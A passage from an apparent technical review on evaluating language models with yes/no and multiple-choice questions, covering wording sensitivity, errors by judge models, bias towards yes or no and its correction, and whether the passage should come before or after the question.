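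The rankings on GPQA support the same conclusion. Under the judge, the four open models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.50. For comparison, swapping the top two of four models and also the bottom two gives 0.6. Adding the three commercial models raised the average to 0.90, probably because they stayed well ahead of the open ones under every template. An evaluator choosing between models of similar strength would get little reassurance from the higher figure. However, rankings can be unstable just because scores are close, so the 0.50 doesn't prove that any model's accuracy changed much.

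Other studies have also found that individual answers change while average accuracy stays steady. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing made no detectable difference to the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, but 8% to 23% of answers changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports large changes in individual answers on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even where accuracy hardly changed.

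*Text2NGAC* (2026) comes closest to separating format errors from real failures. The task was to turn English access rules into formal policies. For a single model, scoring the outputs by meaning instead of exact match removed roughly half of the loss from paraphrasing. The other half was a real failure to extract the policy. This ratio probably won't carry over to yes/no questions, where there are far fewer ways to express a correct answer.

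Romanou and colleagues argue that prompt sensitivity is real and persists in frontier models. In most of the open models they tested, about half of the variation in correctness came from models answering the same item correctly under one version of the prompt and incorrectly under another. But the versions included typos and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases, and they ran each version once. They also told models to reply with an option letter, so some of the variation may still come from format.

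The evidence supports Hua and colleagues on averages, especially where earlier tests used option probabilities, but it doesn't justify treating a model's individual answers as independent of the wording.

### Errors that a model judge adds

A judge also makes mistakes, and they can be mostly in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, had people check a judge's marks on GPT-4o's answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it put the model's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference, and "It does, in most patients" could be rejected for the same reason.

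*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how such errors distort a score. Let *θ* be the true accuracy, *q*₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The expected score is

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, true accuracies of 80% and 70% become scores of 78% and 72%. The judge's errors shrink a ten-point difference between two wordings to six points, so a small spread under a poor judge is weak evidence of stability. This shrinkage is unlikely to explain the result on ARC-Challenge, where Hua and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with people, but agreement was noticeably weaker on NarrativeQA.

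A judge can also make two templates appear to differ in accuracy when they don't. Suppose it accepts every correct one-word reply but only 85% of correct answers written as sentences, and rejects every wrong answer. A model with a true accuracy of 80% under both templates would score 80% with the one that produces single words and 68% with the one that produces sentences.

The wording of the judge's own instructions also affects its answers. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. They gave each judge the same instruction twice and a reworded version of it, so they could subtract ordinary disagreement between runs from disagreement between wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5. Reducing the ratings to "high"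 and "low" shrank the 18.1-point drop to 7.4 points, which is a good reason to ask a judge for a simple decision.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test. When judges chose the better of two responses, two equivalent instructions led to different majority verdicts in five of 20 cases. Comparing a short reply with a reference answer is probably easier than either of these tasks, so the effect may be smaller for yes/no items than either study found. Using one judge instruction throughout keeps this variation out of a comparison between templates, but another evaluator's judge may still give different marks.

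### What to fix before comparing wordings

A model needs a high enough output limit to finish its answer. Verma found that one model scored 0.08% on mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Explanations take more tokens than single-word answers, so evaluators should check how many replies reach the limit under each wording.

Evaluators should score all wordings by the same method and save every reply in full, so that they can correct a faulty rule and rescore the old replies without running the model again. For option-probability scoring, they should also save the total probability on the permitted answers. If "Yes" and "No" together receive only a few per cent, the score is weak evidence of what the model would write.

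For yes/no items, it is sensible to let a simple rule handle replies that consist only of "yes" or "no" and to send the rest to a second model. That model should see the question and the reply but not the reference answer, and should return "yes", "no" or "unclear". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a similar method for multiple-choice tests, which uses a list of text patterns and GPT-4o mini to extract the chosen letter. Extracting the answer before marking it also preserves the information needed to calculate a yes-rate, which can be lost if only "match" or "no match" is recorded.

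An evaluation should keep unreadable replies in the total and report their number for each wording. Berriche and colleagues describe a task on which Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were right, so it scored 100% with the unreadable replies left out and 0.2% with them included, and neither score measures what it knew. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that up to 99% of the medical model Meditron's replies to a set of biomedical research questions were unreadable.

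Some format errors matter in themselves. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that changing words in a prompt could make a model stop answering in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. If a hospital's software needs JSON, this is a real effect of wording, and the evaluator should report it separately from whether the medical answer was right.

Finally, a person should mark a random sample of replies from every wording without seeing the automatic marks. Fifty replies per wording are enough to reveal a large scoring error, but not an error of one or two percentage points. If the automatic scorer rejects correct answers more often under one wording than another, researchers should fix it and rescore all the replies before calculating any difference in accuracy.

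## Separating a shift towards "yes" or "no" from a loss of accuracy

A model can get different scores on the same yes/no questions under two templates even if it tells true from false equally well under both. One template may make the model more likely to answer "yes", which raises or lowers the score depending on how many of the reference answers are "yes".

### Two templates with equal skill

Call an item true if its reference answer is "yes" and false if it is "no". Suppose that under template A a model says "yes" to 90% of the true items and 20% of the false ones. Under template B it says "yes" to 80% of the true items and 10% of the false ones. Write *h* for the share of true items that get a "yes", *f* for the share of false items that get a "yes", and *π* for the share of items that are true. Then

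accuracy = *πh* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)

yes-rate = *πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*

| Share of true items | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Yes-rate, A | Yes-rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 62% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 53.4% |
| 38% | 83.8% | 86.2% | 46.6% | 36.6% |

About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so template A would score 2.4 points higher than B on BoolQ and 2.4 points lower on a benchmark with the opposite mix. The model's behaviour on true items and on false items is the same in every row.

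Under option-probability scoring, the model answers "yes" if Δ, the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", is above zero. A template that adds the same positive amount to Δ for every item turns some "no" answers into "yes", on true and false items alike. The order of the items by Δ doesn't change, so Δ still separates true items from false ones as well as before. If a template reduced the model's ability to tell them apart, the Δ values for true and false items would overlap more.

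A strong bias towards "yes" or "no" lowers accuracy even on a balanced test set, where a model that answers "yes" to every question scores 50%. Low accuracy can therefore come from this bias, from an inability to tell which answer is correct, or from both.

Reporting the yes-rate and the accuracy on each class of item separates a shift in answers from a loss of accuracy. Template A gets 90% of the true items and 80% of the false ones right, and template B gets 80% and 90%. From these figures, a reader can see that switching from A to B lowers accuracy on true items and raises it on false ones, and can calculate the score for any other mix of true and false items. A template that got 80% of both right would be worse than either. The evaluator can calculate all these figures from saved answers, without extra runs.

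The report should also give the share of true items, because a yes-rate of 62% matches the share of "yes" reference answers in BoolQ but would indicate a bias towards "yes" on a balanced test. Accuracy on one class is less certain than overall accuracy because it is based on fewer items. In a test with 38 false items, one answer changes the accuracy on that class by 2.6 percentage points.

### Which way models lean

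Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), tested 16 open models from four families on two balanced sets of about 2,000 questions each. One set covers general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Each question in the other set is about what follows from a sentence of context. Their measure is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions.

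When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge set, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the other set. Adding an instruction and two solved examples reversed the lean of one family on each set. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's lean once and assume it holds for other questions or templates.

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. One version offered a neutral choice, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.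 No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

Part of that conclusion depends on a doubtful comparison. For the "disagree" question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose "void" or its equivalent in the neutral version. But a model that answers "no" when asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid has in effect chosen "valid".

Pairing the two opposite questions is fairer. A consistent model should answer "yes" to "Do you agree?" as often as it answers "no" to "Do you disagree?" The percentages below come from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions.

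| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 41% | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 22% | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 47% | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 8% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −2 |

In this comparison, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. However, all five rejected the stated claim more often in every yes/no version than in the neutral one. That could be because the neutral version listed "valid" first and the models favoured the first option.

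Braun's data also show why a shift towards "yes" or "no" can raise or lower accuracy. On a test about non-compete clauses, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted only nine items in the neutral version, so a shift towards rejection could correct few errors and lowered its accuracy. On a test about confidentiality, Mistral wrongly accepted 40 items, and the same kind of shift raised its accuracy.

The evidence for a preference for "no" is stronger in moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on logically equivalent versions of the same dilemma. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice changed with the wording. The models also favoured inaction more than people did. The two tendencies are easy to confuse because "no" often means leaving things as they are.

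Chatbot training may cause the lean towards "no". Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 leaned strongly towards "no", but the version without that training did not. Bhatt and Ivanova found the opposite for factual questions, where models trained to follow instructions leaned less than versions without that training. Both findings could be right, since training that makes a model cautious about moral advice may not make it cautious about factual questions.

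*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a lean towards "no" on complex reasoning tasks. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that models gave more negative judgements when choosing between two answers than when using a continuous scale. Models that read images tend towards "yes" instead. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues) links this to redundant attention to the system part of the input, which leaves less for both the image and the text.

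### What a reversed question can detect

A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may be biased towards the word "no", towards the position where "no" is printed, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tried to separate these causes using 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The main analysis covers 18 moral dilemmas.

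Huang measured how often a model endorsed a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes", and subtracted how often it did so when endorsing it meant answering "no". This is the same subtraction as in the table above, on a scale from −1 to +1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the result was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", and Huang's figures imply about −0.49 when it listed "no" first. The average, −0.70, is the model's bias towards "no" when the order is balanced. Half the difference between the two results, −0.21, is its bias towards whichever option came last. Fewer of the model's replies were readable than planned, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the bias towards "no" is clearly very large.

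The word "no" also carries a meaning, so Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning effort had seemed almost unbiased when answering "yes" or "no" (−0.08), but with the neutral labels it favoured whichever option affirmed the question (+0.42). Huang concludes that reversing a yes/no question can fail to reveal a large preference for affirming.

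Other label pairs gave similar results for Luna, so the letters are unlikely to be the cause. But the preference might appear only with neutral labels, and not when the options are "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed models' answers.

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's tendency to affirm fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at higher reasoning effort, but its score on the reversed questions hardly changed, so a reversed-question test would not have shown the improvement.

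A lean is easiest to see where the model is undecided. Huang also asked the models to rate each course of action on a numerical scale, which gives a preference *θ* between −1 and +1. The probability of endorsing a course is then modelled as

*p*± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

where *m* is the size of the lean and *s* is how gradually the model's answer changes as its preference changes. The plus sign applies when "yes" expresses the endorsement and the minus sign when "no" does. With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, an undecided model (*θ* = 0) endorses the course 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other. With a strong preference (*θ* = 0.8), it endorses the course more than 99% of the time in both. If factual questions work the same way, a model could seem free of bias on an easy benchmark and lean heavily on a hard one.

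One way around the problem is to have the model give its decision in free text and use a second model to classify it. In Huang's study, judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of these replies, and the resulting decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings.

### Negated questions and health advice

"Approve" and "oppose" are natural opposites. Many factual questions have no such pair, so evaluators often add "not" instead, which can make the answer ambiguous.

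In *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear*, Koopman and Zuccon (2023) asked ChatGPT 100 health questions, such as whether apple cider vinegar works for ear infections, and ran every test ten times. ChatGPT got 80% right and answered "yes" 55% of the time. They then changed "Can X treat Y?" to "X can't treat Y?" and reversed the reference answers. Accuracy fell to 56%, and ChatGPT hardly ever answered "yes".

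This looks like a strong lean towards "no", and a model that always said "no" would score about 50% on an evenly divided set. But "no" can also express agreement with a negative question. If someone asks "Vinegar can't treat ear infections?", a reply that begins "No, it can't" is medically correct. The researchers automatically recorded the first word as the answer when it was "Yes" or "No", so they would have marked this reply wrong. The 24-point fall probably reflects both a real effect and this ambiguity. Reading the explanations ChatGPT gave after each answer would show how much each contributed.

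Adding "Unsure" as a permitted answer lowered accuracy on the original questions from 80% to 33%. "Unsure" always counted as wrong because it was never the reference answer. ChatGPT almost stopped answering "no". It usually chose "Unsure" when the correct answer was "no", and it never answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Measuring accuracy separately for each correct answer shows this shift, whereas the overall score could be mistaken for a large loss of knowledge.

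For 35 of the questions, Koopman and Zuccon also gave ChatGPT a web page that either supported the treatment or advised against it, and told it to weigh the page against its own knowledge. Accuracy was 63%, and when the page reversed ChatGPT's earlier answer, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time. They see this as a warning against relying on search results to make answers more accurate.

The drop from 80% to 63% doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the first figure covers 100 questions and the second only 35, and the instructions also differed. A page counts as "supporting" if it favours the treatment, even if the treatment doesn't work, so many of the pages were misleading. The share of "yes" answers rose from 55% to 62%, but 105 pages favoured a treatment and 79 opposed one, so a model that simply followed its page would have said "yes" 57% of the time.

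Later studies have used far more items and models, but the 2023 result is still useful for writing reversed questions. Evaluators should look for a natural opposite, such as asking about oxygen-poor instead of oxygen-rich blood, because "yes" and "no" then each have only one sensible reading.

### Correcting for a lean

If a lean adds the same amount to every item's Δ, an evaluator can estimate that amount and subtract it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version of this. The method replaces the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probabilities of the permitted answers. It then divides each real item's probabilities by these. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 70% and "No" 30% after "N/A", and 60% and 40% after a real question. The corrected values are 60/70 = 0.86 for "Yes" and 40/30 = 1.33 for "No", so the answer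 changes from "yes" to "no".

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, instead estimate the lean from 100 real questions on which each option is correct equally often. They average each option's log probability over these questions and subtract that average from the option's log probability on every remaining question. The balance matters because more of the correct answers in an ordinary sample of BoolQ are "yes". "Yes" should therefore have the higher average even for an accurate model, and subtracting the difference would push that model towards "no".

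Correcting a model's lean towards one answer can raise its accuracy greatly. On a set of simple reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% and gave the same answer to 91% of the items, although that answer was correct for only half of them. After correction it scored 87.9%, so it could tell true items from false ones much better than its original score suggested. If the lean was towards "no", as it was on yes/no questions generally in this study, the uncorrected model rejected every false item but accepted only about 18% of the true ones. These prompts contained two solved examples, so they weren't zero-shot.

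The "N/A" method raised the same model's score by only 11.8 points, and it lowered scores on the four-option MMLU test by roughly 10 to 14 points. In Bhatt and Ivanova's 2025 tests, a similar correction based on an empty prompt reduced average zero-shot accuracy on both sets of questions. A prompt without content apparently gives a poor estimate of the model's bias towards particular answers on real questions.

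A correction estimated for one prompt format rarely suits another. Bhatt and Ivanova tried 624 transfers between formats, and only 65 kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both bias and accuracy. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the lean towards "yes" or "no" separately for each format. If a gap between two formats disappears once each has its own correction, the gap was mostly a difference in lean.

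Corrected accuracy is useful for measuring what a model has learned, but users receive the uncorrected answers. A product evaluation should therefore report the raw score as its main result, with the corrected score beside it.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare pairs of items, such as which of two rivers was longer. The models' choices often contradicted the figures they gave when asked about each item separately, and the order of the items in the question strongly affected which one they chose.

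### A medical model that scored below "always yes"

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied MedGemma, Google's medical language model, in versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters. One of their tests, MedMCQA, has 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The correct answer is A for 32.2% of them, but the smaller version chose A for 45.9%. When the prompt included three solved examples, it chose A for 76.0%, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 35.7%. Choosing A that often makes at least 76.0 − 32.2 = 43.8% of the answers wrong, regardless of the model's medical ability.

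Telling the model to think step by step lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, to 41.9%. This fall is the net result of changes on 30% of the questions, with 750 right answers becoming wrong and 512 wrong answers becoming right. The share of A answers also rose, to 52.3%, so some of the loss may come from a stronger tendency to answer A rather than from worse reasoning.

The other benchmark takes its questions from the titles of medical papers, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". The passage for each question is the paper's abstract without its conclusion. *PubMedQA* (2019) reports that 55.2% of the 1,000 labelled answers are "yes", 33.8% are "no" and 11.0% are "maybe". Sadanandan and Behzadan compared MedGemma's scores with a 33.3% baseline for random guessing, but always answering "yes" would score 55.2% on the labelled questions.

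| What the prompt contained | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full passage | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| Question only | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| Question and "front-truncated" half of the passage | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| Question and "back-truncated" half of the passage | 44.5% | not tested |
| For comparison, always answering "yes" | 55.2% | 55.2% |

Even with the full passage, both versions scored below a program that ignores the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret the 13.8% as showing that half a passage can mislead the model. Another explanation is that the model may have given nearly the same answer to every question within each test. This is only an inference from the label shares, because the paper doesn't report how often the model gave each answer in these tests. A model that always said "no" would score 33.8%, close to the 34.5% for the question alone. One that nearly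 always said "maybe" would score a little over 11%, not far from 13.8%.

Unreadable replies could also produce such low scores, since the researchers marked them wrong. They report that under 2.5% of replies were unreadable in every condition, but the two rates they quote come from MedMCQA. If the limit also holds for PubMedQA, the 13.8% more likely means that the model answered "maybe" almost every time. A table of how often the model gave each answer would show whether it did.

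The paper's advice on shortening passages also needs checking. It defines back-truncation as keeping the final half of the passage, and its results table describes it the same way. Yet the discussion treats the 44.5% score as evidence that the model relies on the opening, and recommends cutting text from the end. If the definition is right, the result supports cutting text from the start instead. The paper's other scores fit the definition better, since the smaller version got 41.9% with only the results sentences, which come late in an abstract, and 28.9% with only the introductory ones. Anyone who wants to apply the advice should first check the published code to see which half the model received.

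## Deciding whether the passage goes before or after the question

Evaluators have never settled on whether the passage or the question should come first. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) list six earlier papers that put the question first and eight that put the passage first, with two papers on both lists. For small open models, the order can change accuracy by more than ten points, and accuracy is nearly always higher with the passage first. There is less evidence on yes/no items, and most of it comes from questions about images.

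### Reading from left to right

For each token in the prompt, a language model computes a representation, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token means in its context. The model builds these representations in layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's representation, so "arteries" gets a different representation after "pulmonary" than it would alone.

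Most chat models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Developers train these models to predict the next token, and a model that could look ahead would already have that token in its input.

If the question comes first in the artery item from the opening section, the model encodes "Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood?" before it processes anything about the pulmonary arteries, and the passage that follows cannot change that encoding. If the passage comes first, the encoding of the question can reflect the exception.

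Write *h* for the representations of some part of the prompt, *Q* for the question and *C* for the passage. Then

question-first: *h*(question) = *f*(*Q*)

passage-first: *h*(question) = *f*(*C*, *Q*)

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, make the same argument about the options *O* in a multiple-choice test. If the order is question, options, passage, the options' representations depend only on *Q* and *O*, so

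*I*(*h*(options); *C* | *Q*, *O*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information. The equation means that, given the question and the options, the options' representations contain no additional information about the passage.

The last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, can draw on everything before it but can't change how the model encoded those earlier tokens. Ok and Lee argue that the model must therefore compare the evidence with the options in a single step at this token, using options it encoded without the evidence.

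This argument shows that order can matter, but not which order is better. In a passage-first prompt, the model encodes the passage without access to the question. In a question-first prompt, it can use the question and the options while encoding the passage, so it could do some of the comparison at the passage's tokens, before the last token. Only experiments can show how well models do this.

### The gap in multiple-choice reading tests

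Ok and Lee tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four sets of reading questions with four options each. LogiQA has logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, SciQ has science questions, and RACE-M and RACE-H come from English exams in Chinese middle and high schools.

One template gave the passage, then the question, then the options. The other put the passage last. Both ended with "Among A to D, the answer is:", and the researchers used option-probability scoring on the four letters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

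| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.08 | 32.94 | 6.14 |
| SciQ | 94.16 | 86.89 | 7.27 |
| RACE-M | 74.32 | 49.57 | 24.75 |
| RACE-H | 69.48 | 48.76 | 20.72 |
| Average | 69.26 | 54.54 | 14.72 |

Ok and Lee link the larger gaps to longer passages, since RACE passages are about three to four times as long as those in the other tests. Length can't be the whole explanation, because RACE-H has longer passages than RACE-M but a smaller gap. The tests also differ in how much the passage matters. Models can answer many SciQ questions from memory, so the passage adds less in either order.

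### Three explanations

The first explanation is that models are unfamiliar with question-first prompts. Instruction tuning might favour passage-first prompts, so Ok and Lee compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The accuracy gap between the two orders was 14.70 points without instruction tuning and 14.12 with it. Adding five solved examples in the question-first format raised accuracy only from 54.54% to 57.63%.

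They conclude that training data isn't the main cause. These tests can't fully establish that, because both versions of a model learned from the same original text, which might already favour passage-first layouts.

There is also weak evidence that enough fine-tuning helps a model use the passage in either position. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks*, Wang, Gales and Raina (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on exam reading questions and measured how much its answer probabilities varied with the passage, and how much with the question and its options. On a test set of similar questions, the passage accounted for 43.7% of the total influence when it came first and 43.6% when it came last. The model was clearly using the passage in both orders, but the comparison doesn't give accuracy for each order, so it can't show that the model used the passage equally well.

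The evidence is against a second explanation, that a long passage makes the model forget the options before it. When Ok and Lee asked models to repeat each option word for word after reading the prompt, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

The third explanation is causal attention. If it is right, the gap should shrink in models whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Flan-T5 is such a model, because its encoder lets every token in the prompt attend to every other before a separate decoder generates the answer. Its average gap was 2.30 points. The largest version did the task well in both orders, scoring 77.40% with the passage first and 76.01% with it last.

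Ok and Lee also report a gap of only 0.02 points for encoder-only models such as BERT. This is not useful evidence, because those models scored about 21% to 24% in both orders, below the 25% expected from guessing. If a model can't do the task in either order, changing the order will have little effect on its accuracy.

Their appendices contain better comparisons, again in per cent.

| Model | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
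|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 77.56 | 77.99 | 61.64 |
| FalconMamba 7B | 72.19 | 53.96 | 56.75 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, LogiQA only | 66.82 | 46.70 | 47.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly | 87.35 | 75.50 | 66.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, step by step | 92.90 | 90.93 | 72.89 |

Dream generates text in blocks, and each token can attend to those before and after it in the block. The passage raised its score by about 16 points whether it came before or after the question. FalconMamba has no attention, but it processes text from left to right and keeps a running summary, and its gap between the two placements was 18 points. The problem therefore seems to come from left-to-right processing in general.

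When the passage came after the question, FalconMamba and Qwen3-Next did no better than with no passage. Ok and Lee found nearly the same result in the 21 smaller models, and describe a passage placed last as effectively inaccessible. That description is too strong for Gemini, which gained 9 points from a passage placed last and 21 from one placed first.

### Changing what the options can see

Comparisons between architectures leave some doubt because Flan-T5 and Llama differ in much more than attention, so Ok and Lee also intervened inside the 21 models.

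In passage-first prompts, blocking the options' tokens from drawing on the passage lowered average accuracy by 26.8 points, from 69.26% to 42.46%. This is 12 points below the ordinary question-first score, so the block did more than recreate question-first conditions.

The size of the loss also varied widely. The paper's main text reports a loss of 25 to 28 points in each family, but its per-model results average about 40 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 11 for Gemma. Qwen2.5-3B fell to 24.5% on SciQ, about chance level, compared with over 93% when the passage came last. The block probably disrupted the Qwen models in some broader way, so the losses for Llama and Gemma are a better guide to how much accuracy improves when the model can use the passage in processing the options.

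The opposite intervention, activation patching, copies internal states from one run into another. The researchers ran each item in both orders and copied the options' representations from the passage-first run into the question-first run. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average, but the effect again differed by model family, with gains of about 9 points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma and a loss of about 1 for Llama.

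When the question comes first, repeating the options after the passage lets the model process them again with the passage in context. This raised question-first accuracy by 8.2 points, to 62.76%, and each of the 21 models improved on average, making it the most consistent of these results. Repeating the options requires no change to the model's internals, so an evaluator can reproduce the test with any model.

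With the passage last, accuracy fell by 22.4 points when the correct option was A but by only 9.9 when it was D, which fits the explanation poorly. Ok and Lee suggest that later options suffer less because they are nearer the passage. But option D also comes before the passage and is encoded without it, just like option A. The same pattern would appear if question-first prompts made the models choose D more often. Counts of how often the models chose each letter would show whether they did.

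### What step-by-step reasoning changes

A model that reasons before answering writes its reasoning after the whole prompt, so the reasoning can draw on the passage, the question and the options together. When Ok and Lee told the 21 models to think step by step, the gap narrowed from 14.72 to 7.47 points.

However, accuracy fell for both orders, from 69.26% to 58.11% with the passage first and from 54.54% to 50.64% with the question first. The gap narrowed because passage-first accuracy fell more. The scoring also changed, from using option probabilities to extracting answers from text. The paper gives a limit of 16 output tokens for all its experiments. If that limit applied here, it would have cut the reasoning off after about a dozen words.

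The evidence from Gemini is much clearer. Reasoning raised its accuracy in both orders and cut the gap between them from 11.84 points to 1.97. Even on RACE-H, the gap fell from 18.10 points to 2.49. An order effect measured on direct answers therefore poorly predicts the effect when the same model reasons first.

### Questions with free answers

Yes/no items give the model no list of options to compare with the passage, so tests without options are a closer match. Shaier and colleagues ran one in 2024, in which GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 wrote short answers to questions from three reading datasets. Average accuracy was 49.90% with the passage first and 36.44% with the question first. The largest difference was for GPT-J on questions people had typed into Google, where putting the passage first raised accuracy from 33.3% to 64.5%.

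Some models did worse with the passage first. On a dataset of deliberately difficult questions, GPT-2 Large and GPT-J each scored about one point lower that way. In a further test of five models, MPT-7B Instruct scored 25.0% with the question first and 13.0% with the passage first.

These results may overstate how much order affects reading. The question-first prompts ended with the passage and had no closing cue such as "Answer:", so a model that simply continues text might have added to the passage instead of answering. Putting emphasis tags around the passage raised GPT-J's question-first score on the Google questions from 33.3% to 69.0%, higher than its passage-first score without tags. The question's tokens still can't attend to the passage when the tags are added, so that limitation can't explain most of GPT-J's original drop in score.

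Ok and Lee repeated the comparison with ten newer models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The average was 61.18 with the passage first, 49.53 with the passage last and 17.26 with no passage. Adding the passage therefore raised the average by 44 points when it came first and 32 when it came last. The models were using the passage even when it came last, so the near-total failure in the multiple-choice tests looks specific to matching a passage against options.

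The gap widened to 15.14 points when the prompt also included four passages that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. This setup is similar to a search tool giving a model several documents at once.

### What carries over to yes/no items

The words "yes" and "no" mean the same thing whatever the passage contains, so a model loses nothing by encoding them before the passage, and most templates put them at the end anyway. But the question contains a claim that the passage supports or contradicts, much as an option does. On Ok and Lee's account, a model should therefore do worse when a yes/no question comes before the passage, for the same reason it does worse when a set of options comes first. The loss may be smaller, because a yes/no question contains one short claim while a multiple-choice item has four options.

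Direct tests of whether the passage should go before or after the question are hard to find. *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?* (Mao, Middleton and Niranjan, 2023) moved fixed words such as "Question:" and "Answer:" around in prompts for BoolQ, but kept the passage and question in the same order. For one model and type of prompt, the best and worst positions differed by 6.7 points with 16 training examples per answer and by 2.7 points with 128. These results are about the position of labels, but they are still a reason to keep each label attached to its text when swapping the passage and question.

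*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) covers a similar task, deciding whether evidence supports a claim. The researchers padded the prompts to a fixed length and placed the evidence at different points in them. Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. Results fluctuated more for the small version of Llama 3.1 than for the large one. So in a long prompt, an evaluator also has to decide how much other text surrounds the passage.

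In the closest match, *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images and changed only whether the question came before or after the image. POPE is a set of 9,000 yes/no questions, such as whether an image contains a dog. NaturalBench groups its questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a group correctly. The figures are percentages and percentage points.

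| Model | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench, image first | Gain on POPE from image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1% on POPE when the image came before the question. When the question came first, it answered "Yes" to everything and scored exactly 50%.

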